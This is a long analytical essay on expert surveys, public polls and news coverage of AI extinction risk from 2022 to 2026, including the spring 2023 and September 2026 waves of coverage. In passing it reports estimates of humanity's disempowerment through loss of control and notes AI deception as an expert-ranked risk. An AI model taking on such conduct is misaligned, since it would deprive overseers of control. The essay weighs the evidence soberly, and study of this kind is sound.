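Grace and colleagues collected responses to the earlier survey from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and to the later one from 5 to 24 October 2023. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and news coverage of extinction risk from AI surged.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | 14% | 9% |
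| Extinction or disempowerment through AI advances, median | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment through AI advances, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control, median | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control, mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 |

If the coverage had reflected new evidence that advanced AI was more likely to be fatal, researchers should have raised their estimates, but none of the three medians moved. A median can hide changes, especially when many people choose round numbers, but the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance also fell, from 48 to 38 per cent. A small rise is still possible, because only 149 people answered the question about AI advances in 2022. The true change in the mean answer to that question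 could be anything from a fall of about three percentage points to a rise of about four.

Researchers also did not come to share the public's alarm. More than half of those who answered a 2023 question about people's concerns over future AI risks thought these concerns came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

However, the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 forecasts, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. An earlier date makes the danger more urgent even if the eventual danger is the same. The 2022 forecast gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2060, which implies about 33 per cent by 2047. The 2023 forecast gave 50 per cent by 2047. If human-level AI leads to catastrophe soon after it arrives in 5 per cent of cases, the risk by 2047 rose from about 1.7 to 2.5 per cent, or by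 half. The forecasts had therefore changed, as coverage suggested, mostly in how soon AI would arrive, but a rise of half in the risk would not justify a surge in coverage several times as large.

Some of the 13-year drop in the forecast for human-level AI may reflect the mood of 2023 more than new evidence. The survey also asked in both years about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Their dates moved by an average of one year, and eleven moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates couldn't move as far. But even as a proportion, the wait for them shrank much less than the wait for human-level AI, which fell by about a third.

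The median may also have stayed at 5 per cent because researchers' answers do not respond to evidence at all. According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), the median was already 5 per cent in 2016, before anyone had built a large language model. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey that put the same question to researchers in 2019, had a median of 2 per cent. If researchers write 5 per cent whenever they think something is unlikely but serious, the lack of a rise in 2023 is weak evidence about whether the press was wrong. This explanation is less likely because the means and the share of answers above 10 per cent could easily have risen, but mostly fell.

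### Expert opinion in 2025 and 2026

Later surveys suggest that the expected date has kept moving closer. The newest AI Impacts survey, from 2024, is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent LEAP forecasts, from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system that beats nearly all professionals at most non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

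Those years are easy to misquote because they leave out the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it moves the date by which experts give AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving to about 2057. The same adjustment puts the superforecasters' chance of AGI by 2050 at a little over 40 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent in the 2022 tournament. The tournament used a different test, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed, but the difference in wording probably doesn't explain the doubling.

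The panel's views have changed much less. LEAP asked members in summer 2025, and again nine months later, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The scale covers benefits as well as harms, and most experts expected AI to be good for the United States, so the increase shows rising expectations of AI's power but is not direct evidence about its danger.

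Well-known individual forecasters change their minds more. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks the dates they published from 2023 to 2026. The dates mostly moved earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025, and everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. Measured progress in capability did not slow in 2025, when the record score on Epoch AI's index kept rising at about the same rate. Some forecasters may have been correcting dates that were too early. But the press also ran stories in 2025 about GPT-5's disappointing launch, and the reversal is what one would expect if forecasters shared the mood of the press.

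Experts seem to have become more worried by autumn 2026. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 35 per cent chose a slower pace and 38 per cent a faster one. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, and someone can want a slower pace without thinking extinction is more likely.

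The September 2026 wave of extinction coverage can't explain all of this concern. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The petition shows that many insiders were worried two months before the wave of coverage, though it can't replace a survey because it doesn't record how many employees declined to sign. LEAP's answers are from April and May, so they can't show what happened after the coverage. Repeating the 2023 test for September 2026 would require a new round of the AI Impacts extinction questions.

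### Do experts and the press rank risks alike?

Between October and December 2025, experts could compare many AI risks at once in a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which participants see each other's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about the 24 detailed risks in MIT's taxonomy, whose seven broader categories Allaham and colleagues used to sort news articles. The experts expected the most severe harm over five years from these five:

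- dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons
- competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads companies or countries to release unsafe systems
- weapons and cyberattacks
- power centralisation
- false information

News coverage broadly matches the experts' concerns. Malicious use and socioeconomic harm were the two largest categories in the news, and three of the experts' five risks belong to them. But competitive dynamics and power centralisation count as socioeconomic harms only because the taxonomy defines that category broadly, so a newspaper can run many stories in it about lost jobs and still rarely mention the race between AI companies.

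Coverage matches expert concern less well for AI systems that are dangerous in themselves. Dangerous capabilities tied for the highest severity score and had the highest chance of catastrophe among the experts' top five risks, at 21.5 per cent. Yet in the United States, only a fifth of articles on AI's negative effects mentioned any safety failure, including ordinary malfunctions. Environmental harm also received little coverage, appearing in 1.9 per cent of articles in the 27-country study, but it was one of five risks that the experts thought had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe even with practical safeguards.

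That last result depends heavily on how the study defined a catastrophe. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses would count. American regulators usually value a life at over $10 million, which would make a million deaths about a hundred times worse than the financial threshold. Slow economic or environmental damage could pass the financial threshold while doing far less harm than a million deaths.

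The probabilities are also hard to take literally. With no extra safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by late 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the implied total is lower, but it is still far above what most of these experts would probably say if asked for a single figure. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures are beliefs and not calibrated frequencies, and the ranking is more useful than the percentages.

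Experts and the press agreed about the danger of false information, and both may have been wrong. In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, 86 per cent of respondents thought that its spread, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. It ranked first among eleven scenarios, ahead of manipulation of public opinion (79 per cent) and dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73 per cent). The 2024 elections then produced far fewer harmful deepfakes than the press had suggested, but false information was still in the Delphi study's top five more than a year later. Experts may have been thinking of much more than elections, or they may have been influenced by the same stories as everyone else.

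The Delphi study also hints at the second explanation. The risks experts named as their top concerns differed from the ones they rated most severe. People who answer a general question about what worries them may name whatever they have heard about most, whereas people rating severity have to consider each risk in turn.

Experts were well ahead of the press on the automation of AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, a year before the second wave of extinction coverage. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The group was small and hand-picked, and those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most advanced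 systems for internal use, which would leave journalists even less to report.

### How much the answers are worth

A survey's results can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of AI Impacts' extinction question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI extinction. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the 5 per cent median in AI Impacts' survey of researchers. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced between the two surveys, but much of the gap probably arose because people who attend such an event are unusually worried about extinction.

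AI Impacts' sample could have a milder form of the same problem, since 85 per cent of the researchers it contacted didn't take part. About 58 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. In the most extreme case, if every non-respondent would have put it lower, that share would fall to 9 per cent of all the researchers contacted.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think the truth is far from that extreme. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so concern about extinction, or the lack of it, could have influenced few people's decision to take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Most tellingly, respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. A constant bias would also matter less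 for tracking a trend, because it would affect both years. The 2023 survey added four publication venues, but researchers from the new and old venues gave similar answers.

Question wording is a more serious weakness. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked. People who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower numbers. The AI Impacts survey has a similar problem with dates. In 2023, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is a collection of tasks. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that turning individual answers into one date requires further choices about how to fit and combine them.

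These effects make any single estimate unreliable, but they affect the comparison between the 2022 and 2023 surveys much less because the wording stayed the same. Half the respondents estimated the year by which human-level AI would reach a given probability, and half estimated its probability by a given year. The second method gave a wait of 34 years, twice as long as the first, but both were shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

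A sound survey can still mislead people if one of its questions is badly reported. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress up to 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid. The experts' average for "rapid" was 23 per cent, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. These can be very different, because if everyone were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance that most of the panel would choose it would be zero. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, but anyone who had already repeated the original figure would have attributed to the experts a probability they had not given.

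Experts also disagree widely, which a median does not show. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4 per cent. Even without the highest and lowest 5 per cent of answers, individual estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37 per cent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. The AI experts' median is roughly eight times the superforecasters', so a forecaster's starting estimate depends much more on which group they trust than on any change in the medians in 2023.

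Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, but shorter-range questions give some idea of whose forecasts deserve trust. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters' predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how prominent AI would be among the public's concerns. People who follow AI closely may therefore overestimate how much everyone else will notice it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI soon did about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts doesn't show whose long-term view is right.

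LEAP's members may be underestimating how fast AI will improve. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. This is one forecast about one benchmark, so it is only weak evidence that experts' dates for future capabilities tend to be too late. It is even weaker evidence that their estimates of extinction risk are too low, because someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right, or too pessimistic, about whether people can control it.

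## Two sudden waves of extinction coverage, in spring 2023 and September 2026

Researchers' median estimates of extinction risk did not change between 2022 and 2023, but press coverage of that risk surged in spring 2023. A second surge followed in September 2026. People had been saying for years that AI could kill everyone, so a forecaster needs to know why the press took up the claim when it did, because coverage that follows new evidence deserves more weight than coverage that follows someone new making the claim.

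### Spring 2023

The first wave built up over eleven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training more powerful models for at least six months. A week later *Time* ran an article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned of extinction, called for AI development to be shut down. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, left Google and began warning about the technology's dangers.

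On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a short statement on extinction risk. According to Digital Journal's *Doomsday tech* (2026), it called for the world to take the risk as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed it, including the heads of the top American AI companies.

The available counts of extinction stories are too coarse to isolate the spring 2023 wave. Allaham and colleagues' 27-country sample contains about 1,170 articles that mention existential risk, but they span January 2022 to October 2024. The effect on the British public is easier to see. The polling firm YouGov (2023) had tracked for six years what Britons saw as the top threats to human survival, and the share naming AI suddenly rose by ten percentage points.

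Google searches about extinction risk from AI had fallen back by the end of 2023. In Techdirt's *2024* (2024), the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt described a backlash the following year, when California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill and officials in Washington became less receptive to warnings.

### September 2026

The second wave took six days to reach the top of the American evening news. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate under competitive pressure, not fake. Coxon also argued that private companies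 shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people).

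*An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that *The Wall Street Journal* covered the resignation within hours and that Coxon's post had 104 million views by the following day. That number is less impressive than it sounds, because X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen. By 11 September, the news agency AFP was distributing an explainer on whether AI could really kill everyone.

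On 14 September AI was the top story on all three main evening news programmes. Bonilla (2026) complained in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* that two of them had echoed "hysterical fears". Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a conservative site that campaigns against what it sees as media bias, so his account is better evidence of which story led the news than of whether the tone was justified.

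The nearest thing to a count of the September 2026 coverage comes from Yaktu, a French news digest. On 16 September its *Les géants de l’IA veulent créer leur propre organe de supervision* (2026) listed 150 sources from 66 outlets for a single story, about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's plan for a joint body to assess the risks of advanced models. This figure shows how widely one part of the wave had spread, but it can't be compared with the 1,170 articles from the earlier period, which came from a different sample and method.

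Journalists then began writing about the coverage itself. In *BROADCAST BIAS*, a Fox News opinion piece of 18 September, Graham (2026) called it the networks' latest panic. The next day, On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026) discussed a "feverish debate". On 22 September, in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) found that the coverage left readers without enough answers. Two days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) was already describing the tail end of the news cycle. So the most intense coverage seems to have lasted about two weeks, and as in Vasterman's study of Dutch street violence, much of the later coverage was about reactions.

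### New evidence or a new speaker?

The 2023 wave began with GPT-4, a large advance that anyone could try. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index then barely rose for almost a year, so Hinton's departure and the extinction statement made news while the best models were hardly improving. Coverage of those later events showed the public what well-informed people believed, but contained little new information about what AI could do.

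In 2026 the immediate trigger was Coxon's warning. Bode says a recent spate of hacks by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, prompted it. The best models had already outgrown METR's tests by May, and employees of leading AI companies had published their *Pacing the Frontier* petition in July. These changes had been building up for months, so a forecaster following them had no reason to become much more worried on 8 September than on 7 September.

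Hubinger's reply was more informative than the resignation, because he was in a good position to know how prepared Anthropic was, and admitting that it had no plan reflected badly on his employer. But Anthropic presumably had no plan in August either. His post should have made readers more worried if they had assumed that the leading companies knew how to control superintelligence. Those who already doubted it learned mainly that a senior employee would say so in public.

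Resignations like Coxon's will also happen from time to time even if the danger stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies employ 5,000 researchers and each has a 0.2 per cent chance a year of quitting with a public warning. There would then be about ten such resignations a year. The press would probably give only the most dramatic a wave of coverage, and readers would not hear about the thousands who stayed.

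Some of those who stayed disagreed with Coxon. Staff at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind called the extinction warnings vague, according to *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (Linford, 2026), a newsletter summarising a BBC report. Their objection appeared on 20 September, after the peak.

### What Americans thought before the second wave

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The 2023 figures come from one-day polls in April (YouGov, 2023) and November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the 2024 figure, and the later ones are from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

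| Date of survey | Very or somewhat concerned | What was in the news |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | Twelve days after the pause letter |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | Nearly six months after the extinction statement |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% | Stories that AI was "hitting a wall" |
| March 2025 | 37% | Between the waves |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% | Between the waves |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% | Five months before Coxon resigned |

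The April 2023 survey came after GPT-4 and the pause letter, so the table can't show how much those events raised concern. Hinton's departure and the extinction statement came between the first two surveys, and concern was slightly lower in the second, which suggests that the rest of the wave had no lasting effect.

Public concern about AI was lowest in late 2024, when the press was reporting a slowdown although progress had sped up. This shows that public concern was a poor guide to capability, but one low reading can't prove that the public was following the press, especially just after a presidential election.

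By April 2026 concern had risen by nine points from that low without a new wave of extinction coverage. The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative also rose, from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, and was 46 per cent in April 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey from late June 2026, also found that concern about AI in daily life had grown over the years. Given this longer trend, the September wave does not explain all of the public worry that month.

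However, worry about extinction had not made AI a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. The 27 per cent is far below YouGov's 45 per cent, partly because people can be concerned about an outcome they think unlikely.

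### What they thought afterwards

The figures published after Coxon's resignation look much more alarming. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave a figure well above YouGov's. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently describing the same poll, reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Someone could see a moderate risk of extinction and still think it unlikely.

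The highest figure came on 30 September, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned.

Not all of the gap between YouGov's 45 per cent and Quinnipiac's 73 can be attributed to the wave. YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer and 18 per cent chose it, whereas almost everyone gave Quinnipiac an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the figures are 54 and 74 per cent, which reduces the gap from 28 points to 20. The wording probably explains some of the rest, because it is easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race.

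Small differences in wording can produce odd results even in polls by the same firm. In another survey before the wave, YouGov found 41 per cent of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, which is lower than its April figure for AI, even though AI is a technology. The gap may be chance, but it is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points.

Polls that repeat the same question are a better test, and their results are mixed. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, so the wave doesn't seem to have altered how people saw the AI they used. On extinction itself, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while concern among conservatives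 barely changed, going from 45 to 44 per cent.

That comparison spans more than three years, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the wave. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, a 19-point rise among them would add nearly five points to national concern. But national concern was no higher in April 2026 than in April 2023, so some of the liberal increase probably came after April 2026, over the summer or in September, though five points is close to the margin of error.

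Partisan differences were large during the wave. In a survey of 18 to 21 September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. President Trump's dismissal of the fears as a "hoax", reported in Graham's piece, may have kept some Republicans from becoming more worried. But there had already been a partisan gap, with 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans worried that a technology would end humanity. In Britain, where American party loyalties matter less, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported rising concern in the week of the warnings.

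Most Americans wanted AI development to slow down. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and another 30 per cent wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

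These views are weak evidence that the public had accepted the extinction argument. In April, 75 per cent of Americans already wanted more regulation of AI. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tested political messages about AI before the wave, found that people supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People may want AI to slow down for other reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs.

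### A late response, a panic or deference?

One explanation is that the press was responding late to real change. If so, large advances in AI should produce waves of coverage, which shouldn't occur without them. GPT-4 fits this well. But the 2023 wave kept growing after the best models had stopped improving, and the faster progress that began in 2024 coincided with a backlash against the warnings. The hacks and advances of 2026 did come before that year's wave, so the press had something real to respond to, but they don't explain why the response came all at once in the second week of September.

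Bode favours a second explanation, in which the AI industry talked journalists into a panic. He argues that doomsday talk makes AI products sound more powerful, prepares the ground for laws that protect large companies and distracts from harms such as pollution and lost jobs. If he is right, the people who benefit should be the ones who start the waves. The heads of leading AI companies did sign the 2023 statement, and during the 2026 wave three of the companies were planning their own oversight body, modelled on the one American stockbrokers use to regulate themselves.

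The triggers fit this explanation badly. The pause letter called on AI companies to stop work they were spending billions on, and Coxon publicly accused two of them of recklessness. Bode dismisses him as someone who had been at Anthropic for only four months, but omits his earlier work at OpenAI. Bode also says the press and Coxon claimed software had become sentient, but Coxon's resignation post warned about self-improving superintelligence, which could be dangerous without being sentient.

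Weiss-Blatt makes a different version of the panic argument, blaming campaigners instead of companies. She says that wealthy donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, put $1.6 billion into a network of organisations concerned with extinction, and that these organisations' warnings frightened politicians into supporting badly written laws. The funding may explain why reporters could easily find someone to interview about extinction, but it doesn't explain the timing of the waves, because it was there in quiet months too.

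Some commenters on Weiss-Blatt's article disputed it. One denied that the panic had subsided and thought it absurd to say people had expected doom within twelve months. YouGov's figures support Weiss-Blatt on the first point, since concern was falling at the time, although it later recovered. On the second point, another commenter recalled predictions that AI would wipe out humanity in 2024. A failed prediction for one year counts against whoever made it, but it is very weak evidence about a risk spread over decades.

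A warning can be well funded, or useful to a company, and still be true. The critics' evidence about motives is still relevant, because we learn little from a warning that people would issue whatever the facts were. That evidence can justify giving a warning less weight, but it is not evidence that AI is safe.

The third explanation is deference to insiders. Journalists can't easily judge whether a future system would escape human control, so they rely on the standing of the person making the claim. If so, a wave should start when someone with unusual credentials speaks, even if the claim is old. Hinton and Hubinger both fit this pattern. Coxon was much less prominent, but he had worked at both companies he accused and had just given up his job. Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher whom Yaktu quotes alongside Coxon, also drew attention for saying that AI could kill us all.

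Deference explains the timing of the waves better than the other two explanations do, but it is less convincing as an explanation of public opinion. Engagious found that citing warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei was fairly persuasive to liberals but not to conservatives. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An employee who resigns in protest may be more credible than a chief executive, but these polls didn't measure that.

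The most likely explanation is that real advances made the danger more plausible and insiders determined when it became news. The industry's interests probably influenced some later coverage, such as the stories about self-regulation. A forecaster could therefore treat each wave as a reason to look for what had changed over the previous year, and give very little weight to the week it began.

### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

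In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* and several AI researchers argued that talk of extinction was distracting people from the harm AI was already doing. If they were right, a wave of extinction coverage would exaggerate that danger and draw attention away from other dangers.

An analyst compared Google search interest before and after the spring 2023 wave for 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright and well-known critics of AI companies. Searches increased for 11 of the topics and fell for autonomous weapons, the Alan Turing Institute and the linguist Emily Bender.

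Interest in AI as a whole was also growing, which could have hidden some crowding out. The analyst used a statistical model to estimate how searches about extinction affected interest in each topic, after accounting for general interest in AI. The effect was clearly negative for two topics, copyright and AI ethics, and clearly positive for two others, Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. For the remaining ten, it was too close to zero to tell whether it was positive or negative. The largest effects were modest, at 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of interest in extinction.

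The model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. A prominent interview about AI, for example, could raise both and hide a real trade-off. Search data also measure what the public looked for rather than what editors left out.

Governments and donors didn't abandon present harms after the first wave either. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million that August, more than any of its earlier grants to the group. The British government's AI summit in November is the best counter-example. An international summit may be a natural place to discuss global dangers, but three of the four discussions of risk there concerned subjects related to extinction.

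Experiments avoid many of the problems with search data. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

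Polls from 2026 are consistent with this. In April, 63 per cent of Americans were very concerned about deepfakes, compared with 18 per cent for the end of the human race. After the September wave, a Quinnipiac poll found that 52 per cent of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about autonomous AI doing so.

The experiments and polls don't show how newsrooms divide their coverage. People can worry about two dangers at once, but a half-hour news programme that leads with extinction has less time for everything else. In Allaham and colleagues' 27-country sample, which includes the whole of the first wave, articles on societal harms such as job losses and political deception outnumbered those on existential risk by seven to one. Extinction clearly didn't dominate AI coverage in that period. It may have done so for a week or two in September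 2026, but checking this would require a daily count of stories about both kinds of harm.

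## Deciding how far a news signal should move a forecast

A surge in AI news should usually move a forecast only a little, and the exact amount depends on what caused the surge. Researchers who forecast flu, wars and recessions have compared measures of public attention with data from outside the press, so forecasters of AI risk can learn from their results.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated how much flu there was about two weeks before the Centers for Disease Control published its figures. Copeland, Romano and colleagues, in *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account, explain how it worked:

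1. Google took the Centers for Disease Control's past figures for the percentage of doctor visits that involved flu-like symptoms.
2. For about 50 million search terms, it worked out each term's share of all searches in a given place and week. Using shares meant that growth in Google's popularity didn't look like an epidemic.
3. It kept the few terms whose shares had best matched the official figures.
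4. It added those shares together and fitted a straight line that turned the total into an estimate of doctor visits.

Until the winter of 2012–13, the Flu Trends estimates were wrong by an average of 0.30 percentage points, and never by more than 1.13. But for the week starting 13 January 2013, Flu Trends estimated that 10.56 per cent of doctor visits involved flu-like symptoms, when the official figure was 4.52 per cent.

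Copeland and colleagues blamed heavy news coverage of flu, which they thought had led worried people to search for symptoms they didn't have. Google already knew this could happen, because searches for one of the model's terms had jumped in 2008 as soon as *The New York Times* printed it. Google's engineers had built filters to remove such spikes, which usually last three to seven days, but in 2012–13 searches stayed high all season.

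Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, call the evidence for this explanation "tenuous". Flu Trends had performed fairly well during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic of 2009, which probably got at least as much coverage. Its estimates had also been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, including by about 65 per cent at the start of 2012. Lazer and colleagues attribute at least part of the problem to changes in Google's search engine and to Google's decision not to feed recent official figures into the model.

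Google's own numbers partly support the critics. Retraining the model on data up to 2012 would have lowered the estimate for the worst week from 10.56 to 8.21 per cent, removing about two-fifths of the overshoot. The outdated model therefore explains a good part of the error, and news-driven searching may explain much of the rest.

Google responded by making the model discount flu searches when coverage was heavy. Lazer and colleagues warned that this could backfire in a winter with both a lot of coverage and a lot of flu. A forecaster who ignored every wave of AI stories would run the same risk.

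### Forecasting wars from newspapers

News has been more useful for predicting wars. Mueller and Rauh (2018), in *Reading Between the Lines*, collected more than 700,000 articles about 185 countries from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Economist*. They used software to sort the words into 15 topics, such as conflict, justice, sport and economics, according to which words tend to appear together. They then used each topic's share of a country's coverage in one year to predict whether fighting would break out there the next year, and tested the model only on years not yet in its training data, from 1996 to 2014.

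Predicting when a war will start is much harder than guessing which countries are prone to war, so Mueller and Rauh measured how well their model did using only changes within each country. Their score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen year before an outbreak as riskier than a randomly chosen year before continued peace, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.82 for civil wars and 0.73 for all armed conflicts, which include fighting with as few as 25 deaths a year. It did about as well in countries with no previous outbreak in the data.

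Even so, only about one warning in ten was correct, because wars rarely start. At one setting, the civil war model flagged about 80 per cent of the years before an outbreak and 20 per cent of the others. If there were 30 outbreaks in 1,000 country-years (an invented figure), the model would correctly flag 24 of them. It would also flag 194 of the 970 peaceful years, so only 11 per cent of its warnings would be right. Even a good signal of rare AI disasters could produce mostly false alarms for the same reason.

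Countries averaged about 120 articles a year, and nearly 70 more in the year before a conflict. But Mueller and Rauh used only the mix of topics, not the number of articles. That number ranged from one to more than 5,500 and was higher for rich, democratic countries. Much of the warning came from a decline in ordinary news. Stories about courts and law enforcement became less common in the year before fighting began, even after allowing for the growth in stories about conflict. When the researchers removed all the conflict topics, the score for predicting civil wars fell only from 0.82 to 0.79.

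The model could also predict large movements of refugees, which the United Nations counts without relying on the press, so it wasn't just using news to predict more news. A forecaster of AI risk can likewise look at what stories are about instead of how many there are. But a similar model can't be trained for the worst AI risks, because there are no past catastrophes to train it on.

### Indices built from newspaper counts

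Economists also turn counts of newspaper articles into monthly indices. *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) counts articles in ten American newspapers that mention the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "Congress" or "regulation". It divides each newspaper's count by the number of articles the newspaper published that month, puts the results on a common scale and averages them.

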